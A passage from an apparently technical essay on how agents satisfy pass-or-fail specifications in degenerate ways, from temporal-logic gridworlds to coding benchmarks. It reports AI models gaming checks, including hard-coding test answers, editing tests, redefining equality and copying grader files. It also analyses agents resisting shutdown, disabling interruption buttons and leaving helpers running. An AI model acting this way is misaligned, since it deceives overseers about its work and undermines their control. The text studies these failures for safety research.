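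But the same result means that training also preserves the share of passes that exploit the checker. Suppose a model rarely passes on a hard problem, and 90% of its passes are exploits. After training with a small enough β, it passes nearly every time, and 90% of its passes are still exploits.

The choice of reference policy also matters. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that choose each option with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature". This is the KL formula with β = T and a uniform reference policy. Designers often add a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. If this bonus applies to complete plans and there is no other penalty, it has the same effect, so a designer who only meant to encourage exploration would also bring back uniform choice among all satisfying behaviours.

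### Small differences in the chance of success

When success is uncertain, the average score of a plan is its success probability p, so training multiplies the plan's reference probability by exp(p/β). Plans A and B have the same p, 0.97, and their relative odds don't change. Plan C succeeds with probability 0.995, so its odds against the others grow by a factor of exp(0.025/β):

| β | A: careful route | B: breaks the door | C: locks the corridor |
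|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

When the penalty weight β is large, the courier behaves much as the human couriers did. It locks the corridor on most days once β falls below about 0.0064. The change from a cautious imitator to something close to a maximizer is gradual, and the designer controls it by setting β alone.

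That number can be misleading if training is repeated, though. Suppose the designers train with β = 0.1, make the result their new reference policy and train again. Each round multiplies a plan's weight by exp(p/0.1), so after 20 rounds the total factor is exp(20p/0.1) = exp(p/0.005), the same as one round with β = 0.005. The courier now locks the corridor with probability 0.75, even though β = 0.1 looked safe and every round used it.

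### Training without the charge

If the designer removes the penalty and every plan either certainly passes or certainly fails, any mixture of passing plans is optimal. The mixture the learner ends up with depends on the path it takes during training.

Consider a very simple learner that keeps one adjustable number for each plan and turns these numbers into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, known as softmax. It improves by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly moving the numbers in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. This changes each plan's number at a rate of:

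(the plan's probability) × (its score − the current pass rate)

All passing plans have the same score, so the ones that are already likelier gain probability faster. Suppose the learner starts by taking the careful route on 30% of runs, breaking the door on 10% and failing on the other 60%. By the time it passes on 99% of runs, it takes the careful route on about 95% and breaks the door on about 4%. The odds in favour of the careful route over breaking the door have risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1. Under the KL formula, they would have stayed at 3 to 1, and the learner would have broken the door on about 25% of runs.

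In this example, dropping the charge protects the door. If the learner had started by breaking the door 30% of the time and taking the careful route 10% of the time, the same process would have almost eliminated the careful route, because gradient ascent amplifies whichever way of passing was more common at the start.

Making one plan more likely can also raise or lower the probability of others, because a neural network doesn't store a separate number for each plan. The network also learns from a limited number of attempts. An ordinary solution with a probability of 0.001 has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 attempts, while an exploit with a probability of 0.01 is almost certain to appear. The network can therefore start reinforcing the exploit before it has ever tried the ordinary solution.

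## What trained agents select when several behaviours pass

How an agent passes can depend on chance details of training, so researchers have to train agents and observe what they do. Bacchiani trained agents on temporal logic tasks and counted how often they passed in a way that made part of the formula irrelevant. Other researchers have counted how often language models pass software tests without solving the problem.

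### Measuring an idle clause

FrozenLake is a standard test world in which an agent crosses a small grid to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani added an optional activation square and a reset square, and used this formula:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last part of the formula, the reset clause, requires an agent that steps on the activation square to visit the reset square afterwards. One eight-move route to the goal crosses both squares, and another avoids the activation square. Both routes satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

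Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", as in classical vacuity detection, to test whether the reset clause mattered on a successful run. The clause mattered on runs that crossed both squares, because they now fail, but not on runs that avoided the activation square, which still pass.

Conditional vacuity is the fraction of a policy's successful runs in which the clause made no difference. If a policy passes 80 of 100 runs and never touches the activation square in 60 of those 80, its conditional vacuity is 60/80 = 0.75. Conditional vacuity is undefined for a policy that never passes.

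A high conditional vacuity score may be unavoidable. If a wall surrounded the activation square, no successful run would trigger the reset clause. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest conditional vacuity any policy could have while still passing with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because an agent can always take the route through both squares.

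The remaining measure, excess, compares policies that do about equally well. Bacchiani matches each trained policy with the others whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task reward differs from its own by at most 5% of the possible range. The policy's excess is its conditional vacuity minus the average for its matches. For example, a policy with a conditional vacuity of 1 has an excess of 0.4 if its matches average 0.6.

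### Why removing a clause proves little

A designer might test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, retraining the agent and seeing what changes. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. One formula is stronger than another if every run that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Suppose the agent gets a sparse reward, given only at the end of a run that passes, and some policy satisfies the stronger formula with probability 1. That policy then satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1 too. No policy can do better, so it is optimal for both formulas.

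For the courier robot, F delivered ∧ G ¬glass_broken is stronger than F delivered. If the careful route were certain to succeed, it would be optimal with or without the ban on broken glass. Without the ban, breaking the door would also be optimal if it were certain to succeed. A courier retrained without the ban might break the door or spare it, and the result could differ between training runs.

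The same result holds for a reward that gives feedback during the run. Bacchiani's shaped reward assigns each state a number, called its potential, based on the agent's progress toward satisfying the formula. The reward at each step is the new potential minus the old one. Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel, so the total reward is the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential doesn't depend on the policy, and the final potential has one value for all passing runs and a lower one for all failing runs.

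Suppose the initial potential is 0.2, the final potential is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a pass also earns the usual reward of 1. A passing run gets 1 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.8, and a failing run gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. With satisfaction probability p, the expected total is 1.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = 2p − 0.2, which is highest when p is highest. The shaped reward guides the agent step by step, but like the sparse reward, it gives every passing run the same total. If agents trained on the two rewards pass in different ways, the difference must come from how they learned, because both objectives have the same optimal policies.

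Bacchiani also screened 173 published task formulas for a simpler problem. Weakening a clause can't isolate its influence if, for example, weakening another part of the formula gives the same result. Of 4,526 places where a designer might weaken a formula, 631 (14%) passed.

Agents do learn different behaviours when their objectives conflict. Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake agents to reach the goal through the activation square and another 50 to reach it without touching that square. Every agent learned to satisfy its own formula.

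### What the gridworld agents chose

For the main FrozenLake experiment, Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula, the sparse reward and the shaped reward. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much future reward each action will bring in each state. These were the results for the reset clause:

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% confidence interval |
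|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

The excess was positive for 44 of the 50 agents trained with the sparse reward. Bacchiani interprets the negative figure for shaping as a tendency to make the reset clause matter more than it does for comparable agents.

The averages also fit a simpler description, in which each trained agent either always or never steps on the activation square. Under that assumption, 44 of 50 sparse-reward agents would avoid it, as would 24 of 50 shaped-reward agents and 28 of the 49 task-reward agents that satisfied the formula. Shaping would then have left the agents about evenly split, much like the task reward, which ignored the formula. Only the sparse reward would have pushed agents strongly towards avoiding the square.

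This may be because early successes are rare under a sparse reward and the learner tends to keep whatever worked first. An agent that steps on the activation square must also find the reset square before it can earn any reward, so an agent's first success is more likely to be a run that avoided both. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with different reward sizes, learning settings and a second learning algorithm to check that the result didn't depend on one set-up, but it still comes from a single small grid.

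Results differed in the other worlds. In a taxi task, an agent that entered a maintenance-warning situation had to visit a particular location later. Every agent avoided the warning, whichever reward it had, so this duty never arose, though Bacchiani trained only five agents per reward here. In OfficeWorld, where the agent may collect coffee and mail in either order before going to the office, the agents split about evenly between the two orders under all three rewards. The half of the formula describing the other order was then idle, which is unavoidable in an either-or task and does not indicate a fault. In a water tank controller, the audited clauses specified how long the controller must stay in a mode after switching. The physics of the tank forced it to switch, so these clauses always mattered for the agents trained on the formula.

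Avoiding a trigger may be what the designer wants. A courier with the rule G(spill → F cleaned) should ideally never spill anything, but one with the rule G(called → F arrived) shouldn't avoid calls by disconnecting the call button. Both ways of avoiding the trigger give a conditional vacuity of 1, and only someone who knows what the rule is for can tell which is good.

The score does show that nobody has seen the agent respond to the trigger. If somebody bumps into the courier and makes it spill coffee, its perfect record is no evidence that it will clean up. Bacchiani recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger to occur, which would help with both rules. Bacchiani also suggests preferring, or retraining towards, a policy that exercises the clause, but this would be bad advice for the courier that never spills.

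Three of the test worlds come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection that DeepMind built to expose unsafe behaviour. In Safe Interruptibility, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent can prevent this by pressing a button. Of 50 agents trained on the ordinary task reward, 47 pressed the button. Bacchiani's formula was F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, and none of the 100 agents trained on it pressed the button, whether their reward was sparse or shaped. They satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible value, because the supervisor stops an agent on half its runs.

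This results from the prohibition in the formula, not from indifference. Under F goal alone, an agent would succeed half the time if it left the button untouched and could succeed every time if it pressed it. A maximizer would press it, for the same reason that the courier locks the corridor. Bacchiani's theorem doesn't apply to this pair of formulas, because no policy satisfies the stronger one with certainty.

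In some worlds, agents with the sparse reward failed to find any reliable way of passing:

| World | Task reward only | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor: avoid punishable behaviour even when unobserved | passes half the time (50 of 50 agents) | passes half the time (50 of 50) | always passes (50 of 50) |
| Whisky-and-Gold: reach the gold without drinking whisky, which makes later moves unreliable | 27 of 50 agents always pass | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
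| 9×9 grid: visit all the colours and avoid bombs | 0 of 28 agents learn to pass | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9 grid: visit all the colours and avoid a moving enemy | 0 of 11 agents learn to pass | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

On the two colour grids, Bacchiani gave the sparse-reward agents up to two million practice runs, but the result did not change. The shaped reward has the same optimal policies, so the agents failed because they lacked feedback, not because the task was impossible.

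All these worlds are small enough for a computer to list every state and compute the best possible policy exactly. This makes the floors and matched comparisons exact, but also means the results may not carry over to agents controlled by large neural networks.

### Language models and software tests

A set of software tests is also a Boolean task specification, though not one in temporal logic. A program satisfies it if every test passes, and the tests check only the inputs their writer chose. A program that stores the expected answers and looks them up therefore passes, as a degenerate witness.

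Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left most of the test cases, along with the testing script, in a folder that the agents could edit. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and fair tests, three commercial agents did the following:

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
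| Hard-coded answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Many of these attempts failed even the tests that the agent could see. For example, only six of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions passed them. Among the programs that passed, about 10% of Claude Code's and 1% of Codex's were hard-coded or heuristic. Gabor and colleagues regard heuristics as a grey area because a partial solution may be an honest best effort.

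The rates were much higher on the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the increase makes sense because exploits make up a larger share of passing solutions when honest ones seldom pass.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, they changed an expected answer from 2 to 3, so a correct program would always fail. They told the agents to follow the instructions and not the faulty tests, so any pass violated the instructions. With one test altered per task, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks based on bugs in real software projects, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems.

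The models cheated in different ways. On software projects with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but worsened performance on the original, solvable tasks.

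Instructions strongly affected cheating on short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The grading was pass-or-fail under both prompts, so it can't by itself explain the 92%. On the software projects, a similar change of prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Adding a way to stop and ask for human help lowered it further, to 9%.

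The rates above come from tasks with no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured what models do when an honest solution is available. In one task, an agent had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. The copied answers were correct, so a grader that checked only the output would have given both methods the same score.

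Thaman found exploits in 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest rate of any model, and in 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers trained it with reinforcement learning directly on a base model. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but then trained mainly on example answers, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Removing opportunities for exploits, for instance by blocking access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88% without reducing the number of tasks solved.

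An agent can pass a task undeservedly without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven of the tests it had been asked for, but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The agent got credit because the checker was too weak to detect the mistake. In another case, an agent downloaded the original version of the file it was supposed to write. Both runs are degenerate witnesses, meaning they passed without meeting the requirements, but only the second suggests that the agent was looking for a way around the task.

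How evaluators count such passes can change their estimate of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In some runs the model submitted code designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

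| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

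*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects further cases. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted an exploit about 80% of the time on an early version of the MirrorCode task set. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark, and the reviewer judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. In a 2025 METR test, adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the exploit rate at 80%, a much less encouraging result than GPT-5's drop to 1%.

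According to Rogero, studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit tests more often. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures the gap between a program's success on visible tests and on hidden ones, found less exploitation by more capable models. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend over time and warn that exploits may be moving to harder problems. Hidden tests miss some cases, since a few of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed them.

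### Proofs of almost nothing

In formal verification, a proof covers every possible input, but it is only as useful as the statement it proves. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. Without one, the verifier still checks that the program finishes and doesn't perform invalid operations, but it has no general statement about the result to prove.

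*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method of generating verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs from ten attempts at each of 164 simple problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no `ensures` clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification.

The method's prompt included an example without an ensures clause, and the model followed its format, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model was cheating on nearly every problem. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that an ensures clause can state a meaningful condition directly, without referring to a separate specification. The mistake was treating the verifier's acceptance as a measure of correctness.

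Their own system rejects any program whose ensures clauses never refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Trivial specifications, such as "ensures true", may be rarer than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures by a small model trained with reinforcement learning to write Dafny specifications. Four of the specifications were trivial, 60 were meaningful but too weak, and the verifier could not prove the other 51. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how common each kind is among all the model's outputs. Some benchmarks also contain weak specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding*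 (2025) reports results for one collection of problems separately because the specifications there leave more room for trivial solutions.

### Pass-or-fail and partial credit compared

We can't blame pass-or-fail grading for degenerate passes without knowing what happens when agents train on the same tasks with a graded reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two with three small language models in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. One reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The other was the fraction of tests passed. They kept everything else the same, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

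Partial credit sometimes sped up early learning but gave no reliable advantage by the end. In the main experiment, a single attempt passed every test 40.6% of the time after pass-or-fail training and 40.9% of the time after training with partial credit. Given 16 attempts, the pass-or-fail model solved 57.6% of problems and the partial-credit model solved 55.6%. The two models agreed on which training problems they could solve 97% of the time.

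To see why partial credit didn't help more, Li, Liu and colleagues looked at 392 problems on which none of the model's 16 attempts had passed every test. They had another language model sort the failed programs into those close to a correct solution and those that took an unhelpful approach, such as fitting the tests or using a method far too slow. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring unhelpful program passed more tests than the best-scoring program that was close to correct. One brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it received more credit than a more promising program that passed fewer tests because of a logical error.

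So partial credit can reward test-fitting that a pass-or-fail score would count as failure. *Agnostics* (2025) gives a cruder example. A model received 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It often learned to ignore the problem and write a program that printed something like "0". This can earn the most reward on a hard problem. Suppose an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 30% of the time and crashes 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. Under pass-or-fail grading, the honest attempt would earn 0.1 on average and printing "0" would earn nothing.

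In *MONA* (2025), a model wrote tests and then code. Its score was the fraction of its own tests that the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to exploit this arrangement, even though the score was graded rather than Boolean.

FrozenLake is the only case here with a count of vacuous passes under two kinds of feedback on the same task, and the sparse reward produced more of them. But the shaped reward gave every passing run the same total, so the result is about feedback during learning, not about ranking passing behaviours. Testing this directly in language models would require training the same model separately with each reward and counting the degenerate passes each time. Li, Liu and colleagues trained the models but didn't count the degenerate passes. The evidence so far shows that degenerate passes occur under pass-or-fail grading, but not that such grading causes more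 of them.

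## What the agent may do once the task is complete

Suppose a courier robot delivers its parcel at 10 a.m. and has enough battery to run until evening. The formula `F delivered` does not constrain what it does until then.

The automaton for this formula discharges the task by moving from "waiting" to "done" the first time delivered is true, and it stays in "done" whatever labels follow. Toro Icarte and colleagues track discharge by rewriting the formula during the run so that it contains only what the agent still has to do. For example, F(picked_up ∧ F delivered) becomes F delivered after the pick-up and "true" after the delivery, when the agent can no longer fail because every run satisfies "true".

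Let h be any beginning of a run that leaves the automaton in "done", and let π be any policy the robot might follow from then on. Then:

P(F delivered | h, π) = 1 for every π

No policy can do better than 1, so every π is optimal.

Once the robot has delivered the parcel, it can park, wander or smash the glass door, and its satisfaction probability stays at 1. An irrevocable failure also makes the agent indifferent among its remaining behaviours. If the task is ¬glass_broken U delivered and the robot breaks the glass on its way, its satisfaction probability is 0 whatever it does next. It then has no reason to deliver the parcel or avoid breaking other doors.

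### Damage that arrives late

What an agent does before it finishes can also cause damage afterwards. Suppose the courier leans a trolley against the glass door, and the trolley slips and breaks the glass a minute after the delivery. The run satisfies ¬glass_broken U delivered, because the glass was intact until the parcel arrived. If putting the trolley somewhere safer would lower the chance of delivery from 0.97 to 0.969, a maximizer would leave it against the door.

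In *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues describe a robot whose task is to escape from a shelter on Mars. If the airlock is open while the emergency air system is off, the shelter runs out of air two steps later. The robot can open the airlock and leave at once, completing its task before the people inside lose their air. The shelter switches the system on by itself from time to time, but this may happen too late. De Giacomo and colleagues say that a responsible robot would open the airlock, switch on the air system and then leave.

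Even this plan fails under their own formulas, because the airlock is open for one step while the system is still off, which is enough to cause an outage two steps later. The robot would have to switch the system on first.

Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, describes a problem with any date after which an agent's preferences no longer apply. An agent that values nothing after 2100, for example, won't properly protect later years from its waste, and Tyler expects that if it can gain utility by pushing its problems past the cut-off, it probably will. Discharging a task also creates a cut-off, at whatever time the agent succeeds.

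### Nothing left to protect

The same equation supports the view that indifference is a safety feature. Once a robot is certain it has delivered the parcel, its task gives it no reason to resist being switched off, stockpile batteries or guard the parcel. F delivered remains true even if somebody later steals the parcel.

The reward also has to stop. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the step when the agent first satisfies the formula, and none afterwards. If the courier finishes at step 300 of a 1,000-step shift, it loses no reward when somebody switches it off at step 301. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent spends near its final goal after completing the task. Ignoring discounting, the courier would then lose about 700 points by being switched off, which gives it a reason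 to resist.

### What the agent leaves running

An agent that has completed its task has no reason to tidy up either. Under plan C, the courier locks everyone out of the corridor before it sets off. Unlocking the corridor after the delivery would not change the courier's score, so it may still be locked the next morning.

Helpers can cause more trouble than a locked door because they keep acting. Tyler imagines somebody telling a machine to turn itself off and then facing "an army of its minions and hired help" still pursuing the original task. An agent might create such helpers to extend its abilities, or to distribute its work in case somebody attacks its main base.

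This is a particular worry with satisficers, because a simple way to reach a threshold may be to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The satisficer is finished once it reaches the threshold, but the unsupervised helper has its own objective, which may never be complete. Suppose the courier starts a program that keeps as many lifts free as possible. After the parcel arrives, the program goes on holding lifts that other people need. The courier could have called one lift instead, but its specification didn't favour doing so.

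Tyler suggests putting the agent into a quiescent state before switching it off. In this state, its utility depends on not doing what used to earn it utility, so it has a reason to call off its helpers. It should treat machines it has built as parts of itself and switch them off, and keep track of outside contractors so that it can tell them to stop. Tyler thinks these measures would be fairly effective, though not free of risk. However, an agent expecting this change might avoid keeping records of its helpers. In the quiescent state, the agent is also no longer indifferent to what happens after completion, since it prefers some continuations to others.

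### What training does at the finish

Toro Icarte and colleagues end a practice run when the agent satisfies the formula, makes it impossible to satisfy, or reaches a dead end. They then choose a task for the next run. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) keep the run going and give the agent a new subgoal as soon as it completes the current one. Another option is to move the agent into an absorbing state, which it can't leave. If that state gives no reward, the agent's total reward is the same as if the run had ended.

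Synthesis can mark the end of a task just as precisely. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) defines a play as the part of a run before the agent's first stop action.

If every practice run ends when the agent succeeds, it never learns what to do afterwards. Q-learning normally updates its estimate for an action using the reward and the estimated value of the next state. A finished state has no next state to learn from, so its estimates keep their initial values. If these are all zero, every action ties, and the software may choose the first one on its list. If that is "move forward", a robot will drive forward until something stops it.

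A neural network still acts in situations that training never covered, based on what it learned in similar ones. The recipient's desk looks much the same just before and just after the delivery, so the courier might repeat the movements of handing over a parcel. This would be more likely if its input didn't show that the task was complete.

Toro Icarte and colleagues learn a separate set of action values for each formula the agent may still have to satisfy, such as F delivered. When only "true" remains, there is no task left to learn values for, so some other part of the software has to choose the agent's actions. Loading a new task avoids this problem only while there are more tasks to load.

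### Experiments that continue past success

Few experiments show what agents do after completing a task, partly because test software often stops the run at that point. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control simulated robots, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to put down a white mug. After step 340, it commanded the gripper to release the mug over 15 steps. The run ended in success at step 341, so it doesn't show whether the model would have done anything unnecessary afterwards. In another run, a DeepSeek model wrongly concluded that it had finished moving to a stove and spent the last 105 steps commanding the robot's base to stay still. This is only one case of a model staying idle when it believed its work was complete.

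Even tests designed to continue after the goal is met can stop early by mistake. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) reports an evaluation that should have required robots to maintain their goal for 300 steps, but shared software stopped each run at the first step that satisfied the goal. All 173 successful runs with a high-level agent ended this way. In one, a robot that had to store a block while leaving a drawer open received credit while the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second.

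*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for recording robot trials, waits for objects to settle before it records the final scene, because an object may slide after the robot lets go or a drawer may rebound. This checks whether the result lasts, but not what the robot does next.

Manganaris and colleagues come closer to testing behaviour after completion. They ran simulated robots for 1,000 steps on tasks such as visiting one place and then another, and counted the steps each robot spent near the final goal. They compared their own method with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate skill for reaching each goal. These are the averages for the two-stop task:

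| Robot | Success, their method | Steps near final goal | Success, Logical Options | Steps near final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 83.8% | 830 | 98.8% | 11 |
| Quadcopter | 100% | 814 | 98.8% | 32 |
| Four-legged robot | 98.8% | 556 | 91.2% | 53 |

The two quadcopter policies have almost the same success rate, but one stays near the goal for most of the run and the other hardly stays at all. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the Logical Options Framework learns to reach goals, not to remain at the last one. Some of the gap could also come from reaching the goal later or from other differences between the methods. The experiment didn't measure whether the robots that left the goal did any damage.

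Robots without a task provide indirect evidence. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the instruction was empty, five of the six still completed one of the tasks available in the scene in between 30.5% and 94% of runs. Three of them most often put a bowl on a plate. The sixth policy completed a task in only 2.5% of runs. These robots had not yet received a task, but a courier that has finished its task and has no new instruction is in a similar position. Its training may lead it to start another job even though its specification gives it no reason to.

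### Four ways to end the courier's day

The designer could change the courier's task or its software so that a delivery doesn't leave the robot free to do anything. Each of these repairs leaves some problems or creates new ones:

| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt action | The robot moving after it halts | It can't correct a late mistake |
| Time limit | The robot acting after the limit | It may rush, and can do anything between delivery and the limit |
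| Lasting clause, G ¬damage | Any damage covered by the label, however late | It may have to guard against damage for ever |
| Rest state, F G parked | Endless wandering | It may wander for any finite time, then guard its parking space |

With a halt action, the agent decides when to stop and then does nothing for the rest of the run. De Giacomo and colleagues require every strategy to end this way, which prevents the agent from relying on other people. In their example, an agent in a shared kitchen needs clean dishes, and somebody will eventually wash them if it waits. But its strategy must stop on every possible run, including one in which nobody washes anything, so the agent has to wash the dishes itself. The requirement therefore rules out waiting, which may be the least intrusive way to get the job done.

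Where a robot halts also matters, since a courier that stops in front of a fire exit is a hazard. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024), in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, use a special action to end the run and penalise ending it in the wrong place. The penalties grow by a fixed multiplier with each level of severity. If the penalty for a normal step is 0.1 and the multiplier is 50, the penalty is 5 for a step through a bad region, 250 for halting at the wrong kind of goal, and 12,500 for the worst kind of halt. The multiplier has to be large enough that a long detour incurs a smaller penalty than a single worse violation. These penalties give the agent a reason to halt in the right place, but they also rank passing runs by route and length, so the agent is no longer indifferent among them.

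A time limit doesn't depend on the robot choosing to stop. If the office cuts the robot's power at 6 p.m., a courier that delivers at 10 a.m. has at most eight hours to do something else. An earlier limit would shorten this period, but it might interrupt genuine deliveries and could push a maximizer towards faster and riskier routes. Guo and colleagues set a time limit for each subgoal by adding a margin to the longest time a trained agent needed. They use the limit to decide when to give up on a subgoal, but a designer could choose the courier's limit in the same way. Cutting the power wouldn't stop the program that holds the lifts or prevent the trolley from slipping at 6.01 p.m.

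The lasting safety clause F delivered ∧ G ¬damage covers the trolley. But it is no longer co-safe, so delivering the parcel can't guarantee that the specification is satisfied. Suppose "damage" includes anything that anyone breaks in the building, and this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each day. As with G good, this constant risk reduces the probability of satisfaction to 0 over an endless run. If the robot can't change the daily risk, it has no reason even to deliver the parcel.

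Suppose the robot can halve the remaining risk every day by locking more doors. Its chance of avoiding damage forever then rises to about 0.998. A maximizer would keep tightening its control of the building and resist any shutdown that would prevent this, because it again has the open-ended incentive that discharge had removed.

The designer could limit the clause to damage the robot causes. The robot would then have less reason to resist the switch, because it can't cause new damage while it is off, but it would still have to deal with the delayed effects of what it had already done. De Giacomo and colleagues combine a lasting safety clause with a mandatory halt. Their method finds "non-stop" states, in which the clause could still fail later if the agent did nothing more. The courier would be in such a state while its trolley was leaning against the glass, so it would have to move the trolley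 before halting.

This combination removes the endless guarding, because the agent can't act after it halts, but it may encourage more drastic precautions before halting. If the clause covers damage by anyone, the courier may have to seal the whole building before it can halt, and if even that isn't enough, the problem has no solution. The method also relies on an accurate model of what the environment can do.

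Trained agents may violate a lasting clause in their specification. Guo and colleagues tested agents on endless tasks with lasting prohibitions, in runs ten times as long as their training runs. Agents trained with their method broke a prohibition in 0% to 7% of runs, depending on the task. For two earlier methods, the ranges were 4% to 39% and 14% to 40%. The agents were still working towards goals, so these figures don't show how often a robot that had finished its task would do damage.

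Wording the clause in terms of the agent's own beliefs creates another loophole. If the courier must never let its estimated chance of success fall below 0.95, it can switch off its cameras once the estimate is high enough. It will then receive no evidence that could lower the estimate.

The formula F delivered ∧ F G parked requires the robot to deliver the parcel and eventually stay parked for ever. It can still break every door in the building before it parks for good. The formula also fails if cleaners keep moving the robot, so a maximizer has a reason to block them, refuse new jobs or bolt itself to the floor. Tyler describes a similar problem with telling a machine to do nothing after a certain date. The machine might destroy itself, perhaps with a nuclear bomb, to make sure it stays off.

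No finite test can show that a robot will stay parked forever. For tasks of the form F G p, Guo and colleagues count how many steps in a row p has been true when the run ends. A robot that stays parked for 900 steps but gets bumped out of place on the final step would score 0.

Putting a time limit on the clauses makes the task co-safe again. The designer could require the courier to park within ten minutes of the delivery, stay parked for an hour, and cause no damage before that hour is over. Discharge would then come at most 70 minutes after the delivery. The slipping trolley would count as a failure, but a damaged battery that caught fire the next day would not. A longer period would catch more delayed damage but would give the courier a reason to guard its parking space for longer.

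## Whether a second criterion or a stronger formula closes the gap

The designer of the courier robot can simply ban the two plans that cause trouble. Plan B breaks a glass door and plan C locks everyone else out of the corridor, so the designer could replace F delivered with:

(¬glass_broken ∧ ¬corridor_locked) U delivered

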